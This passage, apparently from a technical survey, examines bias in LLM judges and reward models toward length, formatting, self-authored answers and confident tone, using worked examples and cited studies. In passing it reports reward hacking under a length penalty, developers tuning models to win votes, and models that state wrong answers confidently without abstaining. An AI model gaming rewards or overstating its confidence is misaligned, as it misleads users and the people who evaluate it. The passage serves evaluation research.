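However, a resolving variable can block a path only if it lies on that path. In the worked example, information affects both quality and the score, but no arrow runs from quality to the score, because a judge computes its score from the text. Every path from length to even a perfect judge's score therefore bypasses quality. If quality were the only resolving variable, a perfect judge would show unresolved discrimination and only Judge 3 would pass.

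We can test for the missing arrow by changing quality without changing the text. Suppose a short correct answer with a quality of 2 goes to a reader who already knows everything in it, so its quality for that reader is 0. The four judges still give it 2, 2, 2 and 1 points, because the text is the same.

Someone might redraw the graph so that information and burden affect quality, and quality affects the score. Judge 2's formula would then be Q + 0.5I, which leaves one point of length's effect outside quality, exactly the judge's error. But the formula can also be written as 1.5Q − K + 0.25B − 0.5U, which leaves only 0.25 points outside quality. The two versions give every text the same score, so rerunning the judge on edited answers couldn't show which one describes the causal route. Q + 0.5I is still useful for subtracting length's effect on quality from its effect on the score, but it doesn't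 show that length affects the score through quality.

The judge's own estimate of quality does lie on the path to its score, but making it a resolving variable would stop any of the judge's faults from counting as bias. Judge 1's bonus for length, for example, would be excused because it is part of the estimate. Information, burden and correctness avoid both problems because the judge can detect them in the text and they don't depend on its opinion.

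### Who decides which paths are fair

Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of discriminatory paths a "domain specific issue". A fitness test may be reasonable when hiring construction workers but not accountants, so the same path from gender through the test to the decision can be fair for one job and unfair for another. Nabi and Shpitser treat human intuition as the gold standard and reject a method if it gives counterintuitive results in examples. Plečko and Bareinboim expect social consensus and the law to settle most choices.

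No law specifies when an answer should be long, and readers disagree. Yet the choice of which causal paths count as legitimate can determine whether even a perfect judge passes a bias test. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that the wrong definition can suggest unfairness where there is none, or hide it where it exists.

This objection also applies to the alternatives. Parity permits no path from length to the score, which is itself a decision about what matters, and usually a less plausible one. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness already depends on choosing which counterfactual worlds to compare. Listing the permitted paths at least makes the choice explicit, and the task's instructions or rubric can often supply the list. If a rubric rewards completeness and penalizes irrelevant material, the paths through information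 and burden both belong on the list.

### Dependence on the causal graph

An error in the causal graph can lead to a wrong conclusion about bias. Suppose headings make long answers easier to use, but the evaluator leaves headings off the graph. A judge that rightly rewards headings will then appear to reward length directly.

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, criticize the assumption of ignorability, which most causal fairness methods share. Ignorability means that if members of one group had belonged to the other, they would on average have resembled its existing members. These methods usually assume that the random influences on different variables are independent and that no variable in the graph causes the protected attribute, which together imply ignorability. Random assignment guarantees ignorability in a drug trial,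 but ignorability is much less plausible for data on people who have already been selected in some way.

Their example is a disability that halves the time a student can study. Someone who qualifies for law school despite it would probably have been an exceptional candidate without it. A model that assumes ignorability predicts that this person would have been an average candidate, and a decision based on the model would not compensate for the difficulty the applicant overcame.

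Datasets of answers can have the same problem. Suppose a developer keeps only answers with a quality of at least 1, and all of them are average in other merit. Every short wrong answer drops out, so all the remaining short answers are correct, while 30% of the long ones are still wrong. Lengthening a remaining short answer would raise its quality to 3.5, but ignorability implies that it would reach only 2.9, the average for the long answers. The model would therefore estimate the effect of length at 0.9 points instead of 1.5, and a perfect judge might appear to favor length.

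Rewriting the answers avoids this assumption, but researchers still have to decide which variables belong on the graph.

### Do fair judges choose worse answers?

Some economists and computer scientists object that causal fairness can harm everyone it is supposed to serve. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulate a college with 100,000 applicants and limited places. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect preparation and test scores. Its policymakers want more graduates and more diversity, but disagree about how much each matters.

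Nilforoshan and colleagues tested several definitions of causal fairness and, for each one, found another policy that produced more graduates and more diversity. They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, policies satisfying path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, are strongly Pareto dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. This means that everyone concerned prefers the same feasible alternative.

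In their example, both definitions require the college to admit everyone with the same probability. For the applicant with the highest chance of admission, fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance over all the test scores the applicant might have had as a member of the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have the same chance. Repeating the argument extends this to all applicants. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not influence age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

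For judges, the consequences are less extreme. Correctness and other merit correspond to age, since length influences neither. Even if no effect of length were allowed, a judge could still score answers on correctness and other merit, as Judge 3 does, instead of choosing at random.

The preferences are also simpler. People may want a more diverse class, but they rarely want long or short answers for variety, so a judge is dominated if another would choose better answers. Suppose a judge chooses between a long and a short answer from unrelated writers, both of average other merit. It picks the answer with the higher score, or picks at random if the scores are equal. The average quality of its choices is 2.96 for a perfect judge, 2.90 for Judges 1, 2 and 4, and 2.62 for Judge 3. Judge 1 therefore chooses better answers than Judge 3, even though only Judge 3 passes the fairness test.

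This loss comes from forbidding useful paths. If information and burden are permitted, a perfect judge satisfies the definition and no other judge does better. The example is an exception to the theorem because the forbidden path has no effect on quality. With real answers, the list of permitted paths will probably omit some small benefit of length, and forbidding it will slightly reduce accuracy. Forbidding every path can reduce accuracy much more, as Judge 3 shows. Length penalties can also backfire in training. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a permanent length penalty led to reward hacking during the training of a reasoning model.

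The theorem also assumes a fixed population of applicants, whereas a language model in training changes its answers in response to the judge. Only Judge 1 rewards padding, so its advantage over Judge 3 on existing answers could disappear during training.

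## Comparing the judge with human readers, and the case of formatting

An evaluator who can't list every legitimate path can still ask whether a feature changes an answer's score by as much as it changes the answer's quality. On this definition, bias is the excess effect:

excess effect = effect of the feature on the score − effect of the feature on quality

A judge overvalues the feature if the excess is positive and undervalues it if the excess is negative. In the worked example, making a short answer long raises its quality by 1.5 points, and Judges 1 to 4 raise its score by 2.8, 2.5, 0 and 1.5 points. Their excess effects are therefore 1.3, 1.0, −1.5 and 0. Comparing answers of equal quality gave the same figures for the first three judges but wrongly showed a gap for Judge 4.

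Judge 1's figure of 1.3 points is the 0.8 it adds for length itself plus the 0.5 it fails to deduct for the burden on the reader.

The excess also depends on how the answer became longer:

| | Same answer made long | Same answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Judge 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Judge 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Judge 4 | 0 | 0 |

Judge 3's two errors have opposite signs, so a mixture of the two edits could make it look unbiased.

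The definition needs a trusted measure of how the feature changes quality, and the obvious source is people who read both versions of an answer. But human ratings and reward scores have different units, so most studies instead compare how often the judge prefers the edited version with how often people do.

Comparing choices can make a judge look biased when it is only more consistent than the readers. Suppose a list improves every answer by half a point. A reader whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula picks the answer with the list 62% of the time, and a majority of three such readers picks it 68% of the time. A reward model that scores it half a point higher picks it every time. The model's excess effect is zero, but comparing its choices with the majority's gives an excess of 32 percentage points.

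### Five features, with human votes on each

Bharadwaj and colleagues, who wrote the two answers about exercise, compared AI judges with people on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). GPT-4o produced the pairs of answers, following the RATE procedure.

Each feature had questions suited to it. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a poor one.

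Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote served as the reference. Paid online participants judged four of the features, while the researchers judged vagueness themselves because it required expertise. They compared these votes with the preferences of four reward models and three LLM judges, using two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature.
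- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which a judge disagrees with the human majority.

Bharadwaj and colleagues state that a judge's skew should ideally be close to the human skew, because the human skew shows how often readers find the feature an improvement. Parity would instead require a skew of 50%. The table compares the two standards for the reward models.

| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Difference from 50% | Difference from people |
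|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | +39.5 | about 0 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | +10.1 | +26.4 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −2.5 | +26.6 |

Under parity, the reward models' preference for structure is their most severe bias, and their treatment of jargon shows almost none. The ranking reverses when the models are compared with human readers. Readers also preferred structured answers, but they disliked jargon, and the models didn't penalize it.

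The miscalibration results support the same conclusion. Reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% for structure, the lowest rate of the five features (the paper reports 12.6% in a later experiment). The average across all five was 39.4%. The two kinds of judge differed on sycophancy. LLM judges preferred the more agreeable answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people, while reward models chose it less often than people did.

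The result for structure largely justifies the reward models' average preference for lists, but it doesn't show that they favor lists in the right cases. If people chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, a judge that always chose it would disagree with them in only 10.5%, less often than the reward models did. Two judges that each chose it at that rate independently would disagree in 19%. The reward models were therefore only slightly better than chance at identifying the pairs in which people preferred the less structured answer.

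The human votes are also noisy. The paper's agreement figures imply that the three readers were unanimous in about 42% of the structure pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Readers choosing between the two versions at random would be unanimous 25% of the time, though they could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. The finding that people dislike added length is therefore less secure than the finding that they like structure. However, where the paper should give GPT-4o's instruction for removing structure, it prints one for removing agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the versions meant to be plain may have kept some of their structure.

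Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data to find where these preferences came from. When only one of two answers was a list, annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. This figure and the reward models' 89.5% measure different things, because answers in the training data also differed in content and annotators could reject a list for being wrong. When the content was nearly the same, people chose the structured answer about as often as the reward models did.

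The researchers' attempt to correct the reward models supports this reading. They took rejected answers from the training data, rewrote them to add one of the features, and trained the models to keep rejecting them. This reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. For structure, however, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. The increase could be due to chance, but the training did not help with structure, a preference that people already shared.

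### Lists and bold text in other studies

A strong preference for formatting can also come from bad labels. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that adding less than 1% of biased data can give a reward model a significant format bias. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), researchers added two kinds of misleading comparison to clean training data. In 0.7% of pairs, a bold version was labeled better than an identical plain one, and in 1.4%, a list was labeled better than a plain version. An ordinary reward model trained on this data then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

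These rates are almost the same as the 89.5% that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for structure. We can't tell from the rate alone whether a reward model learned a preference that readers share or picked one up from a few bad labels. Removing the suspect training pairs in the planted-data experiment reduced the preference but also substantially lowered accuracy on RewardBench.

Soumik found a much larger gap between judges and people. Five LLM judges compared answers formatted in Markdown, with headings, lists and bold text, to plain prose that had the same content. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 53% of the time. Soumik concludes that the four judges are biased and aren't merely responding to better readability.

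The highest rates are hard to reconcile with the human votes, but two annotators and 30 pairs are too few to show that 73% is too high. The judge may also be more consistent than the readers, which could explain part of the gap. A reader who picks the formatted version 57% of the time may find it slightly better, and a judge that noticed the same slight advantage every time would pick it far more often. People chose structure about 90% of the time in one study and Markdown 57% of the time in the other. The studies used different edits and different readers, so neither figure can be taken as people's general preference for formatting.

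A more demanding test compares a well-formatted wrong answer with a plain correct one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question of why leaves change color in autumn. One is long, has bold text and invents an "autumn hormone". The other is short, plain and correct. The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.03 against −3.05. Readers may like bold text, but few would prefer a false answer because of it.

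The benchmark RM-Bench contains many such conflicts. The table shows FsfairX's accuracy when the more stylish answer is better and when it is worse, before and after three corrections.

| Correction | Stylish answer better | Stylish answer worse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtracting the trend with length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
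| Resetting selected neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Huang and colleagues subtracted the trend, which turned a 39-point advantage for stylish answers into a 20-point disadvantage and left overall accuracy unchanged. Since good formatting deserves some credit, a judge that weighs it correctly should do a little better when the stylish answer is also the correct one. The corrected model did much worse in that case, so it seems to undervalue style.

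The last row shows the method of Shinoda and colleagues. They find neurons whose activity correlates with length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words shared with the question, then hold those neurons at their median values. The method avoids the trade-off for FsfairX mainly because it changes little.

Some benchmarks test only whether a judge favors length or formatting too much. *BiasReducer* (2026) keeps only the Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. Human votes determine the correct answer, so a judge that fails an item disagrees with readers. But a judge that always picked the shorter answer would get a perfect score, because the benchmark leaves out every case in which people preferred the longer one.

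### A judge's preference for its own answers

Researchers who study self-preference, the tendency of an LLM judge to favor answers it wrote itself, have the same problem of separating deserved credit from bias. A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore use human ratings to account for quality. In simplified form, their regression is

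judge's score = β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + other terms

The coefficient β converts human ratings into the judge's units, and γ is the self-preference that remains. The other terms account for the judge's general leniency, the criterion it is scoring, and any favoritism toward models from the same developer.

Suppose β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If the judge's own answers are 0.3 points worse than its rivals' on the human scale, the judge will give both almost the same average score, and a simple comparison of those averages won't show the bias. If its answers are 0.5 points better, the averages will differ by 0.65, of which 0.4 reflects the difference in quality and 0.25 is bias.

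Nine language models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers on six criteria, such as completeness and conciseness. Three trained people also rated every answer. After accounting for the human ratings, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, while Llama 3 8B gave its own answers unusually low scores. The effects were small, but the differences between models were also small. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-preference.

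The researchers also added length to the regression. Judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association practically disappeared once the regression included the human ratings, so the judges had almost no preference for length beyond that of these readers. The longer answers may have been better, or the readers and the judges may have overvalued length to the same degree. The regression can't distinguish these explanations. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people and judges share any other biases, including preferences for length or style.

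### Style also sways people

Human votes probably don't measure quality alone. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. If these ratings were the reference, a judge that properly penalized factual errors would appear biased against long, fluent answers.

Chatbot Arena's organizers faced this problem in their own rankings, which rely on public votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", an adjustment that adds style to the Bradley–Terry model:

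log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

The style features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the style difference is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then put on a common scale. Before scaling, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by a third, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 2%. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, as if every pair of answers had the same style.

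Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so it was hard to separate much of the apparent preference for lists from a preference for longer answers. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Style control treats part of the human preference as a distortion, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues treat a preference that readers share as the standard the judge should match. LMSYS concedes that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". It adds that length may go together with substance, as when an answer explains its reasoning step by step. In that case, the adjustment also removes credit for the explanation.

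LMArena later extended the idea in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added emojis and emotional tone to the controlled features. Scale AI's rival leaderboard also adjusts for length and formatting, and the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) groups them with loading time as "confounding factors". Unlike loading time, a list is part of the answer's text and may be the reason a reader can follow it.

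The most detailed recent evidence comes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works like Chatbot Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes on 116 models. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature raised an answer's odds of winning, depending on what else the regression included.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
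|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emojis | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |

The association with lists nearly vanishes, and the last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bold text remains clearly associated with winning throughout. These features tend to occur together, so a regression can't establish what each one contributes. The associations also varied by task. Code blocks went with more wins in programming questions and fewer in writing tasks, although the tasks were classified only roughly.

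Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues then checked whether adjustment made the ranking agree better with tests of ability. The rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.717 before adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven measures they used, though chance could explain each drop.

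If formatting had merely distorted the votes, removing its influence should have improved the agreement. Stronger models may both format their answers better and get more of them right. But these benchmarks mostly check whether an answer is correct, so they can't measure how much formatting helps a reader. Zilinskas and colleagues leave open whether formatting is a bias or a sign of quality, and recommend publishing both rankings.

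### Whose judgment should be the reference?

The same judge can receive opposite verdicts when compared with different references. The table adds three invented references to the worked example. Hurried voters weigh answers as Judge 1 does, with a bonus for length and no deduction for burden. Experts already know half of the information in a long answer, so its information is worth half as much to them. A written rubric rewards information but omits brevity. The second column gives the value each reference puts on lengthening a short answer, and the columns after it give the judges' excess effects.

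| Reference | Value of length | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality as defined | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Hurried voters | 2.8 | 0 | −0.3 | −2.8 | −1.3 |
| Experts | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Rubric | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

Judge 1 looks perfect to hurried voters, while Judge 3, which gives no credit for useful information, comes closest to the experts.

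Quick votes are plentiful and come from the people who use the answers, but they favor answers that make a good first impression. Developers can also train models to win these votes. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" without making this clear enough. Once developers train for votes, agreement with voters becomes weaker evidence that a judge recognizes quality.

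Experts are better at catching an invented hormone or a wrong diagnosis. They are less reliable at judging how much explanation a beginner needs, because they don't need it themselves. Expert judgments are therefore a better reference for correctness than for length or layout, unless the experts are asked to judge on behalf of the intended reader.

Readers who have had time to check and use an answer should rely less on first impressions. There is a hint of this in Compar:IA's formatting analysis, where bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when people voted after one exchange, but by 7.4% when they voted after several. However, people chose whether to continue, so the difference may reflect their questions rather than closer reading. More deliberate procedures don't always help. In *Style Over Substance*, scoring each quality separately improved LLM judges' evaluations, particularly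 on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers.

Measuring how well readers do on a task can show whether formatting helps without asking for their opinions. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues in teaching materials helped people, on average, remember the material and apply it. This is better evidence than preference votes that formatting deserves credit, although learning from a lesson differs from choosing between two chatbot answers.

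Outcome measures also need interpretation. In June 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a ranking of AI agents that uses signals such as file downloads and retries as well as votes. A user may download a file because it looks professional. Arena originally used simple rules to measure another signal, how reliably an agent runs commands, but the rules sometimes counted correct tests as failures. In October, Arena replaced them with an LLM judge, so part of the outcome measure now relies on the kind of model whose bias others are trying to measure.

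A written rubric is the most explicit reference. It can give correctness priority over presentation and specify when a list is useful, and other people can criticize it. But it omits whatever its writers forgot. In the table, Judge 4 treats length correctly but appears to undervalue it when compared with a rubric that doesn't mention brevity.

Choosing a reference is therefore largely a decision about which influences on a judgment are legitimate. An evaluator who uses quick votes accepts everything that influenced them, and one who writes a rubric specifies which influences are allowed. Arena's practice shows how much discretion evaluators still have. It adjusts its text rankings for style, but since August 2025 its ranking of search tools has used unadjusted votes by default, because style affects those votes differently.

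The excess effect still makes part of the dispute an empirical question. Zilinskas and colleagues propose randomly adding or removing formatting while keeping the content fixed, which would show how much formatting changes votes. To find out how much of that change is deserved, researchers could give both versions to people with a task to complete and measure whether the formatted one helps them finish faster or with fewer mistakes.

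## Confident and hedged answers

An answer can state its conclusion directly or hedge it with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Confidence is harder to judge than length or formatting because its effect on quality depends on whether the answer is correct. A direct tone helps a reader act on a correct answer but makes a wrong one more likely to mislead.

To add this to the worked example, suppose that all answers are short and let D be 1 for a direct answer and 0 for a hedged one. Quality is then

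Q = 2K + D(2K − 1) + U

Directness adds a point to a correct answer and takes a point from a wrong one. The table shows the quality of otherwise average answers and the scores three new judges give them. The last column assumes that half the answers are correct.

| | Correct, direct | Correct, hedged | Wrong, hedged | Wrong, direct | Average effect of directness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
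| Judge 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Judge 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judge 5 adds a point for confidence when an answer is wrong and subtracts a point when it is correct. These effects average to zero, as do the effects of confidence on quality, so the judge's average excess effect is also zero. Yet whenever it compares a direct and a hedged version of the same answer, it prefers the worse one. Judge 6 always rewards confidence, and Judge 7 ignores it.

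The average also depends on which answers the evaluator collects. If 70% are correct, directness raises quality by 0.4 points on average and lowers Judge 5's scores by 0.4. The average excess effect is then −0.8, although the judge hasn't changed.

### Ranking direct and hedged answers

Fein and colleagues, who also compared concise and verbose solutions, propose an order for a reward model that is capable of the task:

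correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

Quality in the table follows this order. Judge 7 also satisfies it, because the order allows ties.

The test used the same five reward models as before, on questions from four datasets covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning tasks. The hedged answers began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

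A judge would be justified in choosing a correct answer slightly less often when it is hedged. In the worked example, a hedge cuts a correct answer's lead over a direct wrong one from four points to three, which lowers its chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula from 98% to 95%. A drop of 20 or 30 percentage points is much harder to defend.

Fein and colleagues then applied the same correction as for length, this time removing the direction that separates hedged answers from direct ones. The accuracy penalty shrank to less than two points in either direction for four models and became a 3.6-point advantage for hedging in DeBERTa. The table averages their results over the four datasets and shows how often each model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer and the direct version of a correct one. The figures for correct answers cover only questions that the model got right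 when neither answer had a hedge.

| Reward model | Wrong: hedged preferred, before | After | Correct: direct preferred, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 70% | 59% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 99% | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 97% | 68% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 95% | 72% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 60% | 98% | 65% |

A judge that always preferred the better version would score 100% in every column. Before the correction, most of the models behaved like Judge 6 and chose the direct version almost regardless of whether it was right. Afterwards, the four newer models chose the better version 60% to 72% of the time, both when the answer was right and when it was wrong. They improved greatly on wrong answers but lost much of their justified preference for the direct version on correct ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at about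 70%, so the loss would not have shown up on that benchmark.

### Lucky guesses and honest hedges

The proposed order ranks a correct, direct answer first even if the writer was guessing. This is reasonable for someone who reads only that answer, since a correct answer without needless doubt is the most useful one. But training reinforces the habit that produced the answer, and a habit of guessing confidently also produces confident errors.

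The rubric in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a method for generating preference data, gives its top level both to correct, confident answers and to answers that make minor mistakes but say precisely where they may be wrong. It gives the lowest level to answers that are confident and entirely wrong.

An order alone can't determine whether honesty pays, because that depends on the size of the gaps. Let a be the reward for directness in a correct answer and b the penalty for it in a wrong one. A writer whose chance of being right is p gains from directness on average when

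p × a > (1 − p) × b, or p > b / (a + b)

If sounding confident gains as much when a writer is right as it loses when the writer is wrong, the writer should sound certain whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check whether sources support a claim, sets a lower threshold. Part of its reward adds 0.15 times the model's stated confidence when the model is right and subtracts 0.10 times that confidence when it is wrong. This correctly rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes it in wrong ones, but the model gains from claiming full confidence whenever it is more than 40% likely to be right. *SEVA* argues that overconfident errors do more harm than confident correct answers do good, which would justify making the penalty larger than the reward.

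A scoring rule can solve this problem when the writer states a probability. The Brier score, written so that higher is better, is

score = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The expected scores are

- for stating 90%: 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75
- for stating 70%: 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79

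The expected score is 0.79 minus the square of the gap between the stated probability and 70%, so the writer scores highest on average by stating the true chance, 70%. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

The four possible scores here are 0.99 for a right answer stated with 90% confidence, 0.91 for a right answer at 70%, 0.51 for a wrong answer at 70% and 0.19 for a wrong answer at 90%. Fein and colleagues propose the same order. A lucky overconfident answer can therefore outrank an honest hedge, but overconfidence does not raise the score on average, because stating 90% instead of 70% gains 0.08 if the answer is right and loses 0.32 if it is wrong.

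The Brier score doesn't always reward being right, however. A wrong answer with a stated probability of 10% scores 0.99. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a training method called RLCR, from Damani and colleagues at MIT, that fixes this by combining correctness with the Brier penalty:

reward = outcome − (stated probability − outcome)²

Correct answers then earn at least 0 and wrong ones at most 0. An honest writer whose chance of being right is p earns p² on average, so becoming more accurate also raises the average reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same kind of reward differently. It assumes that each user wants an answer only if its chance of being right exceeds that user's threshold, and averages the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. By contrast, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in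 reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) places rewards based on correctness alone at the overconfident extreme of its range.

Penalizing wrong answers more than "I don't know" doesn't guarantee that a model will learn when to decline. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which is 75% for λ = 3. Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering most problems even when its chance of being right was below that threshold. At four times the critical penalty, it declined even some problems that it had always solved before training.

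### When the judge can't check

A judge can't treat correct and wrong answers differently unless it can tell them apart. Suppose it thinks an answer has a probability p of being correct. In the worked example, the expected effect of directness on quality is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The judge should therefore add 0.8 points for directness when it is 90% sure the answer is right, ignore tone at 50%, and deduct 0.4 points at 30%.

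After the correction, the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested showed some of this pattern. They preferred the direct version of the correct answer 33% to 48% of the time on questions they had originally got wrong, and 59% to 72% of the time on questions they had got right. Preferring the hedged version of a correct answer violates the proposed order, but it makes sense if the judge is uncertain that the answer is correct.

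Fein and colleagues also added explicit "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to correct answers and recorded which label each model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should favor higher labels on questions it can answer. This correlation was at most 0.35 before any correction. Removing the directions associated with the labels raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of each direction left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged, so full removal had probably discarded useful information.

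A judge that can't check an answer might use the answer's tone or length as evidence. Tone is weak evidence when a language model wrote the answer. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's internal confidence from how consistently it gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, then calculated its average confidence when it used each hedging phrase. For GPT-5, these averages predicted the model's confidence with an error of 0.11 on the same task and 0.26 on other tasks.

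Most models ranked phrases fairly consistently across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged statements. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged statements, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A judge may therefore learn something from the presence of a hedge but little from its wording.

Models can also fail to hedge when they should. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers told 11 leading models the penalty for a wrong answer and allowed them to abstain. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty rose from 1 to 100 points. A direct answer from such a model is weak evidence that it is correct.

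The judge's own estimate may also be too high. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. A judge that overestimates p will reward confidence in wrong answers even if it applies the formula correctly.

### From the 2024 experiments to current judges

Two studies from 2024 found that AI judges favored confident answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added confidence scores to answers from RewardBench. They gave one copy of each answer a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, as Judge 6 would, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer.

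Leng and colleagues then retrained reward models to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Simply removing the preference for confidence wouldn't teach the models this distinction. On school mathematics, a version of Llama3-8B trained with the new reward had a 6.4-point lower calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. However, people may reject a correct answer because it is badly written, and the method would then teach the reward model to prefer low confidence in a correct answer. The researchers reduced this risk by using pairs with a clear difference in score.

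*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested LLM judges with the EMBER benchmark. In its 2,000 question-answering items, the judge received a reference answer and had to decide whether another answer was correct. GPT-4o added expressions of confidence or doubt to the answers without changing their facts. The table shows how often four of the five judges accepted correct answers originally written by GPT-4.

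| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

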